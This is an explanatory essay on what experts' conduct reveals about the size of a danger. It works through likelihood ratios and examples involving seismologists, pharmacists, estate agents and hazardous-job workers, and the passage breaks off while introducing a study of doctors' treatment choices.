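# What experts' behaviour tells us about the size of a danger

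## The argument and how to weigh it

People who cannot measure a danger themselves often judge it by how experts behave. If those who understand a hazard best keep living near it or working with it, onlookers conclude that it must be small. The same reasoning appears in arguments about advanced artificial intelligence, where some of the researchers who warn of catastrophe also build the systems they warn about. The inference has no settled name. Decision theorists have studied one half of it, what a person's choices show about her beliefs, and philosophers have studied the other, when one person's belief is evidence for anyone else.

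A hazard is something that can cause harm. Its size is the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity, and a person's exposure is the share of the hazard that falls on them because of where they are or what they do. A hazard is local if a person can escape all or most of it by leaving the place or the job. For example, a family escapes most earthquake risk by moving out of California. A hazard is shared if it falls on people wherever they live or work. Leaving gives no protection from a shared hazard, so staying is weak evidence that a person is calm about it.

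### A seismologist at home

The seismologist Paul Reasenberg gave an unusually frank account of the expert's side of this in *Late Night Musings of an Earthquake Seismologist* (1994), published in the San Jose Mercury News a week after the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles. He researched California's faults, and for 18 years he had owned a 1906 wood-frame house in Palo Alto, near the San Andreas fault.

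He gave odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a magnitude 7 earthquake somewhere in the San Francisco Bay Area within 30 years, and assumed his readers had already heard them. Over his 18 years in the house he had paid about $5,000 in earthquake premiums, for a policy with a 10% deductible that might never pay him anything. He had spent about $1,500 more on a retrofit that bolted the house to its foundation and added posts, beams and reinforced walls. He also described himself as very risk-averse. He wore a bicycle helmet, took the high-option cover on his car and preferred safe investments that paid little.

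The seismologist thought a magnitude 7 earthquake twice as likely as not, but suppose a neighbour down the street knows only that he has not moved. She might infer that he doesn't consider a great earthquake a serious prospect. She would be wrong about his opinion, though she might still be right that the street is a tolerable place to live. She can fairly conclude only that an informed and cautious man judged his house worth living in after he had bolted and insured it, and her own house may not be bolted.

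### The argument in numbered premises

The neighbour starts from the observation that the experts stay. Written out, the rest of her argument runs:

1. The experts know the hazard better than other people do.
2. They would act differently if they thought it large.
3. The experts whom onlookers can see are a fair sample of those who know the hazard.
4. What the experts believe about the hazard tracks the facts.
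5. So the hazard is small.

The neighbour makes two inferences: the expert stays, so he must think the hazard is small, and he thinks it is small, so it must be. The first fails if experts would stay even if they thought the hazard was large, perhaps because the pay is good or their families are settled. The second fails if their beliefs are wrong. An expert can know more about a fault than anyone else and still misjudge it, because the record is short or because the whole field shares a mistake, so the list needs a premise about accuracy as well as one about knowledge. An unfair sample can undermine both inferences, since the experts who left may have held different beliefs on better evidence.

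### The likelihood ratio

The premises need not be perfectly true for the observation to count for something. How much it counts depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hazard is small divided by its probability if the hazard is large. To use it, take the odds that the hazard is small (the chance that it is small divided by the chance that it is large) and multiply:

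odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a hazard is large, so her odds that it is small are 4 to 1. She then sees an expert stay near it. If 95% of experts would stay near a small hazard, with the other 5% leaving for unrelated reasons, and only 5% would stay near a large one, the likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 5, or 19. Her odds rise to 76 to 1, and the chance that the hazard is large drops from 20% to about 1.3%. This large change from one observation depends almost entirely on the assumption that experts would flee a large hazard.

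| Chance that an expert stays if the hazard is large | Likelihood ratio of staying | Chance that the hazard is large, after an expert stays | Chance that the hazard is large, after an expert leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 1.3% | 83% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 12% | 71% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 19% | 33% |

People who find the argument convincing usually have in mind how likely experts are to stay when there is little to fear, which is 95% in every row. If 90% would stay even when the danger is large, seeing one stay lowers the reasoner's estimate that it is large by only one percentage point, from 20% to 19%. Seeing one leave would raise it from 20% to 33%, so an onlooker who wants information should watch for the rare expert who leaves.

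For seismologists, the right row is probably nearer the bottom than the top. The Almanac's *USGS in Menlo Park* (2004) gave the San Andreas fault as the likely reason that the US Geological Survey (USGS), which studies earthquakes, had stayed in Menlo Park despite very high rents and house prices. Bob Wallace, the town's senior figure in earthquake science, lived in nearby Portola Valley. People who study faults live near them partly because the work is there, and some also have family roots in the area. Lucy Jones, a seismologist Californians see on television after every large earthquake, guaranteed another major earthquake in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *It's a big task for Lucy Jones* (2014). She also told the columnist that she was a fourth-generation Southern Californian and wanted her descendants to go on living there.

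The forecasts have varied. Reasenberg's odds of 2 to 1 amount to 67% over 30 years. About a decade later, in the weeks after Hurricane Katrina, Scientific American's *Easing Jitters when Buildings Rumble* cited a study that gave the Bay Area a 25% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or greater within 20 years. The blogger elmerdata, in *The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley*, reports a later USGS figure of 51% for 2014 to 2043. A count of seismologists' home addresses would very probably not have shown which of these forecasts was current.

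Weak evidence from hundreds of stayers adds up if each expert decides independently. At the bottom row's ratio, fifty independent stayers would lower the 20% to below 2%. But if fifty people live in a town because the same employer is there, their decisions aren't independent, and the neighbour should count them as closer to one observation than to fifty.

### From conduct to belief

Even if the neighbour could see everything the expert chose, including his insurance, she could not infer his beliefs from his choices without assuming something about what he values. Decision theorists call this the identification problem. Tsakas (2023) explains in *Belief identification by proxy* that choices reveal beliefs only if one assumes that the value of a payoff does not depend on which outcome occurs.

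In his example, a man has an illness that has left him paralysed, and he may or may not recover within the year. His wife is indifferent between refusing and buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her in either case, her indifference implies that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he recovers, because they could spend it together. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies a 75% chance. Observing more of her choices would not show which description is right, because both imply the same choice on every bet she could take. Leonard Savage, whose theory underlies the standard method, admitted that the problem was serious and said that he would live with it until something better came along.

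Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes a case closer to the neighbour's. You want to know who will win an election in a distant country, so you watch how a local expert bets. She is sure that a certain candidate will win, but she thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no winnings would matter to her if he won, so her bets will mislead you about her forecast. The worse she thinks an outcome would be, the less her bets reveal about how likely she thinks it is.

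Tsakas proposes a way round this, which is to have the person bet on a second event in which she has no stake of her own. The husband might enter a drug trial, for instance. Once his recovery or paralysis is settled, his wife has no reason to care whether he took the drug or the placebo, so she bets on that question honestly, and we can work back from her bets to what she believes about his recovery. In a later paper, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), Baccelli argues that the problem can be solved in more cases than the literature had supposed. But these methods are for someone who can design the bets, and a neighbour who only watches a house can't. The neighbour can learn only so much from Reasenberg's insurance, because a risk-averse man buys cover at a probability that a gambler would ignore. Reasenberg himself told his readers that what they did about earthquakes would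 reflect their own values.

### From belief to the world

Suppose the neighbour has learned what the expert believes. Some philosophers deny that this gives her any evidence about the hazard. John Hardwig held that an expert's word shows only that the expert has evidence, and that this is not itself evidence for the claim. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, argues that Hardwig's view fails on a natural reading of "evidence" as whatever raises a claim's probability. Moretti seems right on that reading, since experts are more likely to have good evidence for a claim when it is true.

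The problem lies in joining the steps. Roche and Shogenji, in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, start from a known fact about probability: one thing can support a second, and the second a third, while the first gives the third no support. Suppose half the geologists in a town have read the fault map and believe what it shows, while the other half have never read it and think the hazard is small regardless. Everyone who has not read the map stays, and half of those who have read it move away for work, whatever it shows. Staying is then a sign that a geologist thinks the hazard is small, because those who stay are disproportionately people who never read the map. Thinking the hazard is small is also a sign that it is small, yet staying is no sign that the hazard is small.

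Roche's *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* gives a condition that rules out such cases. One fact screens off another if, once you know the first, the second gives you no further information about the question (LessWrong, *screening off*). Here, the condition is that once you know what an expert believes, her staying gives you no further information about the hazard. In the imagined town it does, because an expert who stays has probably not read the map.

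LessWrong's example also applies to the neighbour. Experts presumably believe a claim because of the arguments for it, so their belief is no additional evidence to somebody who already has those arguments. A reader of Reasenberg's newspaper who had heard the 2 to 1 odds already knew much of what she could have learned from his conduct about the chance of an earthquake.

When the screening-off condition holds, the two steps combine as follows. The top row of the table in effect assumed an expert who never misjudges a hazard. An expert might instead be wrong one time in ten, in either direction, and stay with 95% probability if she thinks the hazard small and 5% if she thinks it large. She would then stay beside a large hazard 14% of the time (nine-tenths of 5% plus one-tenth of 95%) and beside a small one 86% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 6, so seeing her stay lowers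 the reasoner's probability of a large hazard from 20% to about 4%, rather than to 1.3%. If her judgement is no better than a coin toss, the ratio is 1 and her conduct gives no evidence of the hazard's size, however sincere she is.

### Small, thought small, or worth bearing

Someone who sees an expert stay despite a hazard may conclude that the hazard is small, that the expert thinks it is small, or only that the expert finds it worth accepting. People move from one of these conclusions to another without noticing, but staying most directly supports the last.

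An expert can sensibly regard an earthquake hazard as small for herself and very large for her city, and where she lives reflects at most her view of the danger to herself. Jones told Scientific American that people fear earthquakes out of proportion to the risk to their lives, and the magazine put an American's lifetime odds of dying in one at about 1 in 120,000. That average includes tens of millions of people who live nowhere near an active fault, so a Californian's risk is higher, though probably still modest. The same article reported an estimate that a major earthquake on the Puente Hills fault in Los Angeles could kill several thousand people and cost $250 billion.

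Physics Today's *Living dangerously?* (2014) retells the story of Jun Apostol, an accountant who in 1978 bought a house beside an active landfill east of Los Angeles. The house was cheap and shortened his commute. The US Environmental Protection Agency later put the landfill on its list of badly contaminated sites, and Apostol has said that he does not regret the purchase. His choice shows what he would accept at that price, but it is a poor measure of how toxic the landfill was.

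### Looking at conduct more closely

We can often learn more about a danger from how an expert lives near it than from whether she stays. The Los Angeles Times columnist who interviewed Jones had a rule for earthquakes: "If Lucy Jones won't do something, I won't either." Jones had once refused to consider a house in a fault-study zone, and she said she would not live in an unretrofitted concrete building. Inferring that something is dangerous because Jones avoids it, as the columnist did, is sounder than inferring that the region is safe because she lives there. She had strong reasons to stay in Southern California regardless of the earthquake risk, but no comparable reason to live in a concrete building.

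Crosscut's *Quake question for you* (2007) asked Seattle geologists about their own homes, in a survey that it called highly unscientific. None of those who replied bought earthquake insurance. This is weak evidence that they felt safe, because more than eight in ten of the state's homeowners also went without, and when experts do something about as often as everyone else, it reflects little of their special knowledge. The policies were also poor value, since a typical deductible left the owner of a $600,000 house to pay the first $60,000 of damage. Some of the geologists said they avoided slopes and soft soils. Joan Gomberg, a USGS seismologist who had studied the city's earthquake risk, planned to tie her old house to its foundation, which she thought was a better investment than a policy.

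We can apply the same arithmetic to Reasenberg's bolting his house as to his staying in it. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five seismologists with old houses would bolt them if the danger to the house were large, and one in five if it were small. The likelihood ratio of bolting, for small danger against large, is then one quarter. A neighbour who began at 4 to 1 on "small" and then saw the bolts would end at even odds. If his staying had the ratio in the table's bottom row, it would barely shift her back. The bolts also reduce his own risk, so his staying afterwards is evidence about the danger of living in a bolted house.

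## Cases where private conduct reveals knowledge

Experts' conduct reveals the most about what they know when they choose for themselves, can easily choose otherwise, and bear the consequences. Economists have studied several such cases by comparing informed people's choices with everyone else's, or with the choices the same experts make for clients. Their studies of painkillers and houses involve no danger, but they isolate the effect of knowledge unusually well. Studies of hazardous jobs show how much of that effect remains when a worker's health is at stake.

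### What pharmacists buy

In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own aspirin, with the same active ingredient and dosage, for $1.99. A shopper who can't tell whether the more expensive tablets are better might wonder which ones a pharmacist buys. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) answered that question with purchase records from a panel run by the market research firm Nielsen. Panel members scan the barcodes of the packaged goods they buy, and the records covered 125,114 households and more than 77 million shopping trips between 2004 and 2011. About 80,000 panel members gave their occupations in each of two surveys, and in the later one they also tried to name the active ingredients of five well-known headache remedies.

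The average respondent got 59% of the ingredients right, and pharmacists got 89%. Pharmacists chose a national brand of headache remedy only 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average household.

Those percentages alone could reflect pharmacists' incomes or the shops they use, so the researchers compared purchases in the same chain, area and quarter, and adjusted for income and other household characteristics. Having a pharmacist or doctor as the main shopper still raised the store-brand share by 15 percentage points. Staff discounts and free samples don't seem to explain the difference either, because occupation also had a sizeable effect among people no longer working.

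The researchers also looked only at shoppers who had named every ingredient correctly and firmly believed that store brands were just as safe. Among these shoppers, occupation made almost no difference to what they bought. This is good evidence that pharmacists buy the cheap tablets because of what they know.

Experts' preference for store brands depended on the product. Chefs bought store brands of salt, sugar and baking soda 77% of the time, against 60% for the average household, while health workers bought these staples much as other people did. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, however, chefs were only 2% less likely on average to buy the national brand. In 93 of them chefs leaned towards the brand, though most of the individual differences were too small to distinguish from zero. Experts will therefore pay for a brand when they think it worth the money, so their refusal to pay for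 branded aspirin suggests they think it isn't. The Seattle geologists who went without earthquake insurance did not differ from their neighbours in this way.

The inference still needs an assumption about values, as Tsakas showed for bets. Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that a brand is really worth the same to an expert as to anyone else. They acknowledge that this could be wrong if believing in a brand makes the tablet work better, in which case a shopper who copied the pharmacist might get less pain relief. Panel members may also be more careful about prices than other Americans, so pharmacists outside the panel may buy brands somewhat more often than 9% of the time. Neither possibility seems a strong enough reason for a shopper not to copy the pharmacist.

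### How estate agents sell their own houses

Pharmacists might have recommended the same tablets that they bought, but estate agents have a reason to recommend one thing and do another. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared houses that agents sold for clients with those they sold for themselves. The sample was 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago, including about 3,300 of agents' own houses, according to *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. After adjustment for the recorded features of each house, the agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

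The commission explains why an agent waits longer to sell his own house than a client's. The selling agent typically keeps 1.5% of the price. If a $300,000 house would fetch 3.7% more after another week or two, the owner would gain about $11,100 and the agent about $167, and the agent would bear the cost of marketing it during that time. He therefore does better by persuading the client to accept the current offer. When he sells his own house, he keeps nearly all of the gain from waiting.

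The most plausible reading is that agents know waiting brings a higher price, and wait when the house is their own. They might instead own better houses in ways the records omit, or be more patient than their clients. But patience alone wouldn't explain why the gap was wider where the agent had a larger information advantage over the client, as Levitt and Syverson (2005) found in the working paper that preceded the article.

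A client who wants an agent's honest opinion of the market should look at how the agent sells his own house. How he sells a client's house reveals much less, because he bears little of the result.

Decisions to sell can also carry information about a whole neighbourhood. Kurlat and Stroebel, in *Testing for Information Asymmetries in Real Estate Markets*, studied places where some sellers know more than others about how the area is changing. House prices tended to fall after better-informed owners became a larger share of a neighbourhood's sellers. This is close to the neighbour's question about seismologists, except that the useful signal came from informed people selling their homes.

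### Workers who learn that a job is dangerous

Someone who takes a dangerous job may know very little about it on the first day. In the economist W. Kip Viscusi's theory of job risk, workers learn about a hazard from experience and quit if what they learn is bad enough. *Job hazards and worker quit rates* (Viscusi, 1979) and several related works analyse this behaviour, and *Worker Learning and Compensating Differentials* (Viscusi and Moore, 1991) sets out the theory in a simple two-period form. A worker picks either a safe job or a job that may injure her. She starts with an estimate of her chance of getting through the first period unhurt. She raises the estimate if she does and lowers it if she gets hurt, then decides whether the pay still makes the job worth keeping.

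Suppose a worker thinks it equally likely that her job injures 2% or 20% of its workers a year. By her estimate, she has an 89% chance of getting through the first year unhurt. If she does, her estimate for the next year rises only to 90%, because most workers would be unhurt at either rate. If she is injured, it falls to 82%, because injuries are ten times as common at the higher rate.

In this model, a worker who has a good first period never leaves, and those who quit have learned something bad. It also explains why new recruits are poor evidence of safety. Given two jobs with the same pay and the same average risk, a worker does better to try the one she understands less, because it may turn out to be safer than she feared, and if it doesn't, she can leave. A colleague who has stayed for ten years is better evidence, because she has had time to learn how dangerous the job is.

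Workers seem to notice ordinary dangers. *Job Safety*, Viscusi's encyclopedia entry on Econlib, describes a study of 496 workers in which the share who called their job dangerous rose with their industry's injury rate. It went from 24% in industries with five or fewer disabling injuries per million hours worked to 100% in industries with forty or more, such as logging.

To show that beliefs about danger affect workers' decisions to stay, a researcher would ideally change what workers know and nothing else about the job. Viscusi and O'Connor came close in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984). They showed chemical workers new hazard labels and recorded who would demand more pay or quit. A new label doesn't change a worker's commute, mortgage or fondness for the town, so if she becomes less willing to stay after reading it, the information is the likely cause. In *Risk Perceptions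 in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market* (1991), a summary of his research, Viscusi wrote that hazard warnings had influenced both the risk beliefs of workers at four chemical plants and their willingness to do the job. He attributed a warning's effectiveness to how much new information it gave people.

This is the best support in the literature for the premise that people would act differently if they thought a hazard was large, but it has two weaknesses. The workers only said what they would do, and saying you would quit is much easier than quitting. The researchers also made sure that the workers saw the labels, which many people never read outside an experiment. *Individual Rationality, Hazard Warnings, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (Viscusi, 1996) cites a study in which only 69% to 74% of patients who received a leaflet with their prescription claimed to have read it.

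Records of actual quits avoid the problem of relying on stated intentions. Viscusi attributes about a third of all quits in American manufacturing to workers discovering that the hazards were worse than they had thought. Viscusi and Moore followed 857 workers through the early 1980s and matched them to death rates by state and industry. They expected longer-serving workers to understand the risk better and therefore to give up more in wages for better injury benefits. The pattern of quits supported this, although the sample covered only heads of household and excluded farm workers and black workers.

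### How much one worker's staying is worth

Robinson (1990), in *Worker Responses to Occupational Risk of Cancer*, tested whether workers respond to the risk of cancer, which is much harder to notice than the risk of a crushed hand. He built a cancer risk index for 231 occupations. For each of 114 chemicals known to cause cancer, he multiplied a measure of its toxicity by the fraction of workers exposed to it, gave less weight to part-time or controlled exposure, and added up the results. He matched the index to 1,837 people in national surveys of young men and women. Workers in occupations with a higher index were more likely to report unhealthy conditions, so they had recognised at least some of the risk. Those who reported a high level of exposure were 3.4 percentage points more likely to quit over the next two years than comparable workers who did not.

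The effect is statistically detectable but small, and we can use it to estimate the likelihood ratio roughly. Suppose 20% of workers who report no serious exposure quit within two years, so that 23.4% of those who report serious exposure quit. The chance that a worker stays is then 80% in the first group and 76.6% in the second, a likelihood ratio of about 1.04. Even if 40% of the first group quit, the ratio would be only 1.06. This matches the bottom row of the table in the previous section, where one expert's staying barely changed the estimate.

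Quits across a whole workforce are more informative than one employee's behaviour. In a plant of 1,000 people, the same assumptions imply about 200 departures if conditions are healthy and 234 if they are not. If the workers decide independently and the plants are otherwise alike, a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. So a personnel manager could learn something about a hazard from several years of quit rates. She would learn more by asking people why they left, since on Viscusi's figure about two in three manufacturing quits have nothing to do with newly discovered danger.

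Robinson also found that worried workers could act on their beliefs by supporting a union. Those who reported unhealthy conditions were 11.8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for one, a far larger difference than the one in quitting. Counting only departures would have missed most of the concern.

### Conditions that favour the inference

The conduct of the pharmacists, the estate agents and the workers is informative for similar reasons. Five conditions help make it informative, and the cases meet them to different degrees.

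1. The person has good information. Pharmacists know what is in the tablets, agents know local prices, and workers can see many of the things that injure people. Econlib notes that workers know least about poorly understood health hazards that nobody has brought to their attention.
2. She gets feedback, meaning that she finds out fairly soon whether she judged well. A headache goes away or it doesn't, a house attracts a better offer or it doesn't, and in a dangerous plant somebody soon gets hurt.
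3. She has a cheap alternative. The store's own aspirin is on sale in the same shop, and an agent can usually wait another ten days. Leaving a job costs more. EPI's *Risk without reward*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, rejects the view that markets alone protect workers, and it forms part of a project arguing that employers and workers do not bargain as equals. If that is right, many people stay in jobs that they know to be dangerous.
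4. She bears the consequences herself. This is the whole difference between the agent's own house and his client's.
5. She has no audience to impress. Nielsen's panel members knew that a research firm would see their purchases, but Bronnenberg and colleagues found no change in store-brand buying associated with the survey. Chemical workers who told researchers what pay they would demand had more reason to exaggerate, in case their employer was listening. People who expect others to draw conclusions from their conduct may choose it for that purpose.

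The pharmacist's case is the strongest because she meets all five conditions fairly well. The chemical worker meets the fourth condition because her own body is at risk, but she meets the others only in part.

### When the harm is rare and catastrophic

Feedback is least informative when a harm is rare. The worker in the earlier example could distinguish a 2% injury rate from a 20% rate within a few years. Suppose instead that she works beside a tank that may explode, and wants to know whether the chance is 0.1% or 1% a year, again a tenfold difference. The table gives the likelihood ratio from a run of years without an explosion.

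| Years without harm | Injury: 2% a year against 20% | Explosion: 0.1% a year against 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 58 | 1.2 |

After twenty years without an accident, a worker who faces ordinary injuries has excellent evidence that her job is the safe kind. A worker beside the tank learns about as much from twenty such years as the first worker learns from one. She may feel just as confident, and an onlooker who sees two experienced people stay in their jobs can't tell that the one beside the tank has almost no relevant experience.

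Viscusi's theory also depends on a second period. A worker can reasonably try a job she doesn't understand because she can quit after a minor injury. Being able to quit doesn't help her if the first injury is fatal. Harm that builds up unnoticed, as it did in the many doctors who once smoked, creates a similar problem because the warning comes after most of the damage.

When people have no experience to correct their beliefs about a rare danger, they can overestimate or underestimate it. Viscusi reports that people tend to overestimate small risks, particularly those in the news, but treat a hazard nobody has mentioned to them as if its probability were zero. People who stay near such a hazard might therefore have made no judgement about it.

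Even pharmacists become weaker guides when the possible harm is extreme. A pharmacist who buys CVS aspirin instead of Bayer saves 4.3 cents a tablet. If she would count a fatal tablet as a loss of $5 million, her choice makes sense only if she thinks the store brand causes at most about one more death per 116 million tablets than Bayer does. She may well be right, but she can't have learned this from her own experience or her customers'. She is relying on manufacturers and regulators, and so is the shopper who copies her. In 2006 a recall of store-brand acetaminophen followed the discovery that some pills could contain metal fragments. A pharmacist who had taken the brand for years without trouble would have had little warning.

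The personal consequences an expert faces also become a poorer guide to the size of a catastrophe as it grows. A worker who would die if the tank exploded has the same reason to leave whether the blast would kill ten people or ten thousand, unless she cares about the others.

A danger's rarity doesn't necessarily make it harder for an expert to avoid, or mean that others are watching her. Nor does it always leave her badly informed, because people who study rare events can use records, measurements and theory to make up for what they haven't lived through. A seismologist can estimate how often a fault ruptures from evidence far older than her career. But an onlooker can ask for that evidence directly, and he will learn more about the fault from it than from the twenty uneventful years she has lived nearby.

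## Staying as a trade between risk and reward

The worker beside the tank might know exactly how likely it is to explode and stay anyway, because the job pays well. People accept danger in return for things such as money, interesting work or a house near their parents. Her staying therefore sets an upper limit on how dangerous she thinks the tank is, and the more she gains by staying, the higher that limit is.

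### The benefit-over-loss bound

Let *B* be the yearly benefit of staying, compared with the best alternative open to her. Let *L* be the loss she would suffer if the harm happened, and *p* the extra chance of that harm that she thinks she runs by staying for the year. On average, staying costs her *p* × *L*. If she weighs the two sides this way, she stays only when *B* is at least *p* × *L*, which means that

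*p* ≤ *B* / *L*

Economists compare the risk of death with pay by using the value of a statistical life, which is the money people accept for a small extra risk of death, divided by that risk. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 a year for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed that year. One extra death is expected among them, so the value of a statistical life is the total they accept, $10 million.

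Suppose a dangerous job pays $20,000 a year more than the safe job a worker could have instead. Dividing $20,000 by $10 million gives 0.002, so she stays as long as she thinks the job's extra risk of death is below 1 in 500 a year. Over thirty years, a risk of 1 in 500 a year adds up to about a 6% chance that the job kills her (1 − 0.998³⁰). An onlooker who sees her stay can't rule out that she thinks the risk is nearly that high.

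The round $10 million is slightly out of date. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the figure that the department uses to judge safety rules. That figure, adjusted for prices and real incomes, was $10.2 million for 2017 and $14.2 million for 2025. The 2025 figure lowers the ceiling to about 1 in 710 a year, or 4% over thirty years.

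The bound also shows which hazards an onlooker can tell apart by watching what a person does. The tank in the previous section had either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of exploding each year. A worker who knew the chance, and who would certainly die in an explosion, would stay for an extra $20,000 if it was 0.1% and leave if it was 1%. For an extra $150,000 she would stay in both cases, so an onlooker could not infer the chance from her staying.

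Pay is also the only part of *B* that outsiders can see. *Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas, 2025), a review of how economists study working conditions, cites American data in which 40% of moves from one job to another are to lower-paying firms. If our worker values her colleagues and the interest of the work at another $30,000 a year, the ceiling rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 200.

### Large risks and very high pay

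The value of a statistical life is a price for small risks and doesn't apply to large ones. Applying the bound to a premium of $10 million a year implies that the worker would accept certain death. She would refuse, partly because she wouldn't live to spend the money. Mas makes a similar argument about working conditions in general, that a measured willingness to pay describes workers' preferences at one point and may be a poor guide to them elsewhere.

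We can correct for this by counting the premium only if she survives. Say her life at ordinary pay is worth *L* to her, and death is worth nothing. If she leaves, she has *L* for certain. If she stays, she has *L* + *B* with probability 1 − *p*. Staying is at least as good as leaving when (1 − *p*)(*L* + *B*) is at least *L*, which gives a ceiling on *p* of *B* / (*L* + *B*).

| Yearly premium | Simple ceiling, *B* / *L* | Ceiling if only survivors enjoy the premium |
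|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $1 million | 10% | 9% |
| $10 million | 100% | 50% |
| $100 million | 1,000% | 91% |

Even the corrected column is too high for the largest premiums, because it is calculated as if the hundredth million were worth as much to her as the first. If no salary could make her life more than a quarter better than it is at ordinary pay, she would refuse any risk above 20%, whatever the offer. Higher pay probably also raises *L*, since richer people tend to pay more for safety. The Department of Transportation adjusts its figure for real income for this reason.

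At very high pay, then, the simple formula overstates the danger a person would accept. But we still can't infer from experts staying that the danger is small, because even a ceiling of 2% a year is far above what most people would call a safe job.

### Danger money, and staying without it

If workers could move freely between employers, employers would have to pay extra to fill dangerous jobs, because nobody would do one for the pay of a safe job. Economists call this extra pay a compensating wage differential. *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* traces the idea back at least to Adam Smith in 1776. If the theory held exactly, the premium would be a rough measure of how dangerous workers thought the job was. A large premium would then be a warning, and workers staying for the money would not be evidence that the job was safe.

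The evidence for the theory is mixed. A 1980 review, cited in the same paper, found some clear support for it but an uncomfortable number of exceptions. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, calls the model a cornerstone of labour economics but adds that estimates of the differentials have had persistent credibility problems. Mas is more negative. He thinks methods that infer workers' preferences from wages have generally failed to produce reliable estimates, largely because they assume perfect competition.

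Jobs with better conditions also tend to pay more, which is awkward for the theory. In 2014, benefits such as health insurance made up more than twice as large a share of total pay at the 80th percentile of the American wage distribution as at the 20th. The theory can explain some of this, because people who earn more can afford to take part of their pay as comfort or safety. But Mas argues that when competition is imperfect, some of the jobs open to the same worker are better overall than others, and a bad job need not pay extra for being bad.

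A worker with poor alternatives may therefore stay in a dangerous job without any extra pay for the danger. Suppose she earns $30,000 at a dusty plant. Safe jobs in the area also pay $30,000, but none is vacant. The only other work she could get pays $22,000, so she gains $8,000 a year by staying, though a survey of wages would show no premium. If she is behind on the rent, that $8,000 may matter so much to her that she trades money against risk as if *L* were $2 million. The highest risk she would accept is then 1 in 250 a year, twice the limit for the worker with the $20,000 premium. Her ordinary wage is therefore not a reliable sign that the plant is safe.

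Weak bargaining power can also distort estimates of the value of a statistical life. A Cato Institute article cites its authors' earlier finding that these estimates were a third to a half lower when they included the effects of employers' power over wages. Workers who can't demand much extra pay for a risk look as if they don't mind it or don't believe in it.

### One choice, two opposite beliefs

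The bound is only as accurate as the onlooker's guess at *L*, which depends on what the person values. This is the identification problem from Tsakas's example of the paralysed man, where it arose because his wife might value a dollar more if he recovered. It also arises when a dollar is worth the same whatever happens, because people differ in how much they mind a risk.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, uses a game common in economics experiments to show how little a choice can reveal. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as a sign that people care about fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences (selfish or fair-minded) with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. With $100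 to divide, one type offers $25, one offers about $67, and the other four all offer $50. Two of those four are selfish, and offer half only because they think a lower offer would save too little to justify the extra risk of rejection.

People can likewise stay in the same hazardous job despite holding opposite beliefs about its danger. Two engineers, Ruth and Omar, might each earn $20,000 a year more at a chemical plant than they could elsewhere. Ruth thinks the plant is dangerous but is fairly relaxed about risk. Omar thinks the danger is a tenth of what Ruth believes, but he is extremely cautious.

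| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of death per year | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Loss from death, in money | $4 million | $40 million |
| Expected loss per year | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Lowest premium each would accept after learning that the chance is 1 in 1,000 | $4,000 | $40,000 |

Both stay, but both would leave if the company cut the premium below $16,000. A respirator that halved the danger would be worth $8,000 a year to each. An observer could never tell them apart by watching more choices of this kind, because every choice depends on the chance multiplied by the loss, and that product is the same for both.

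Other kinds of data would distinguish Ruth from Omar. The simplest approach is to ask each for a probability, as Manski recommends. Since the early 1990s economists have increasingly asked people in surveys to put numbers on their chances of losing a job, becoming a victim of crime or dying. A researcher could also watch how Ruth and Omar behave around a hazard whose size they both know. If Omar pays ten times as much as Ruth for the same reduction in a known risk on the road, he probably minds death ten times as much, so he must accept the plant because he thinks it less dangerous than she does. Or the researcher could give them both the same trustworthy figure for the plant, as in the table's last row. Ruth would be pleasantly surprised, and Omar would resign. Viscusi and O'Connor ran a test of this sort when they showed hazard labels to chemical workers.

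Economists have more often handled the problem by assuming that people already know the true odds. To calculate the value of a statistical life from wages, for example, they typically divide the wage premium by the recorded death rate, which assumes that workers know that rate. Manski calls it "hopelessly optimistic" to expect such knowledge generally. Young people choosing whether to go to college would have to know how much a degree will earn them, which labour economists with far more data still disagree about. The assumption also doesn't help someone trying to learn the size of a danger from an expert's conduct. Economists use a known risk to work out what people value, but an onlooker who doesn't know the risk would have to guess what the expert values, and a wrong guess would make her estimate of the danger wrong too.

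### Doctors who had the same odds

We could see how far choices can vary when beliefs are fixed by studying experts who all have the same facts. *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves* (Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher, 2011) came close to this with a postal survey of American primary care doctors. Each doctor read about an illness and two options, with the odds stated. Some doctors, picked at random, had to imagine that they were the patient, and the others had to say what they would recommend to a patient.

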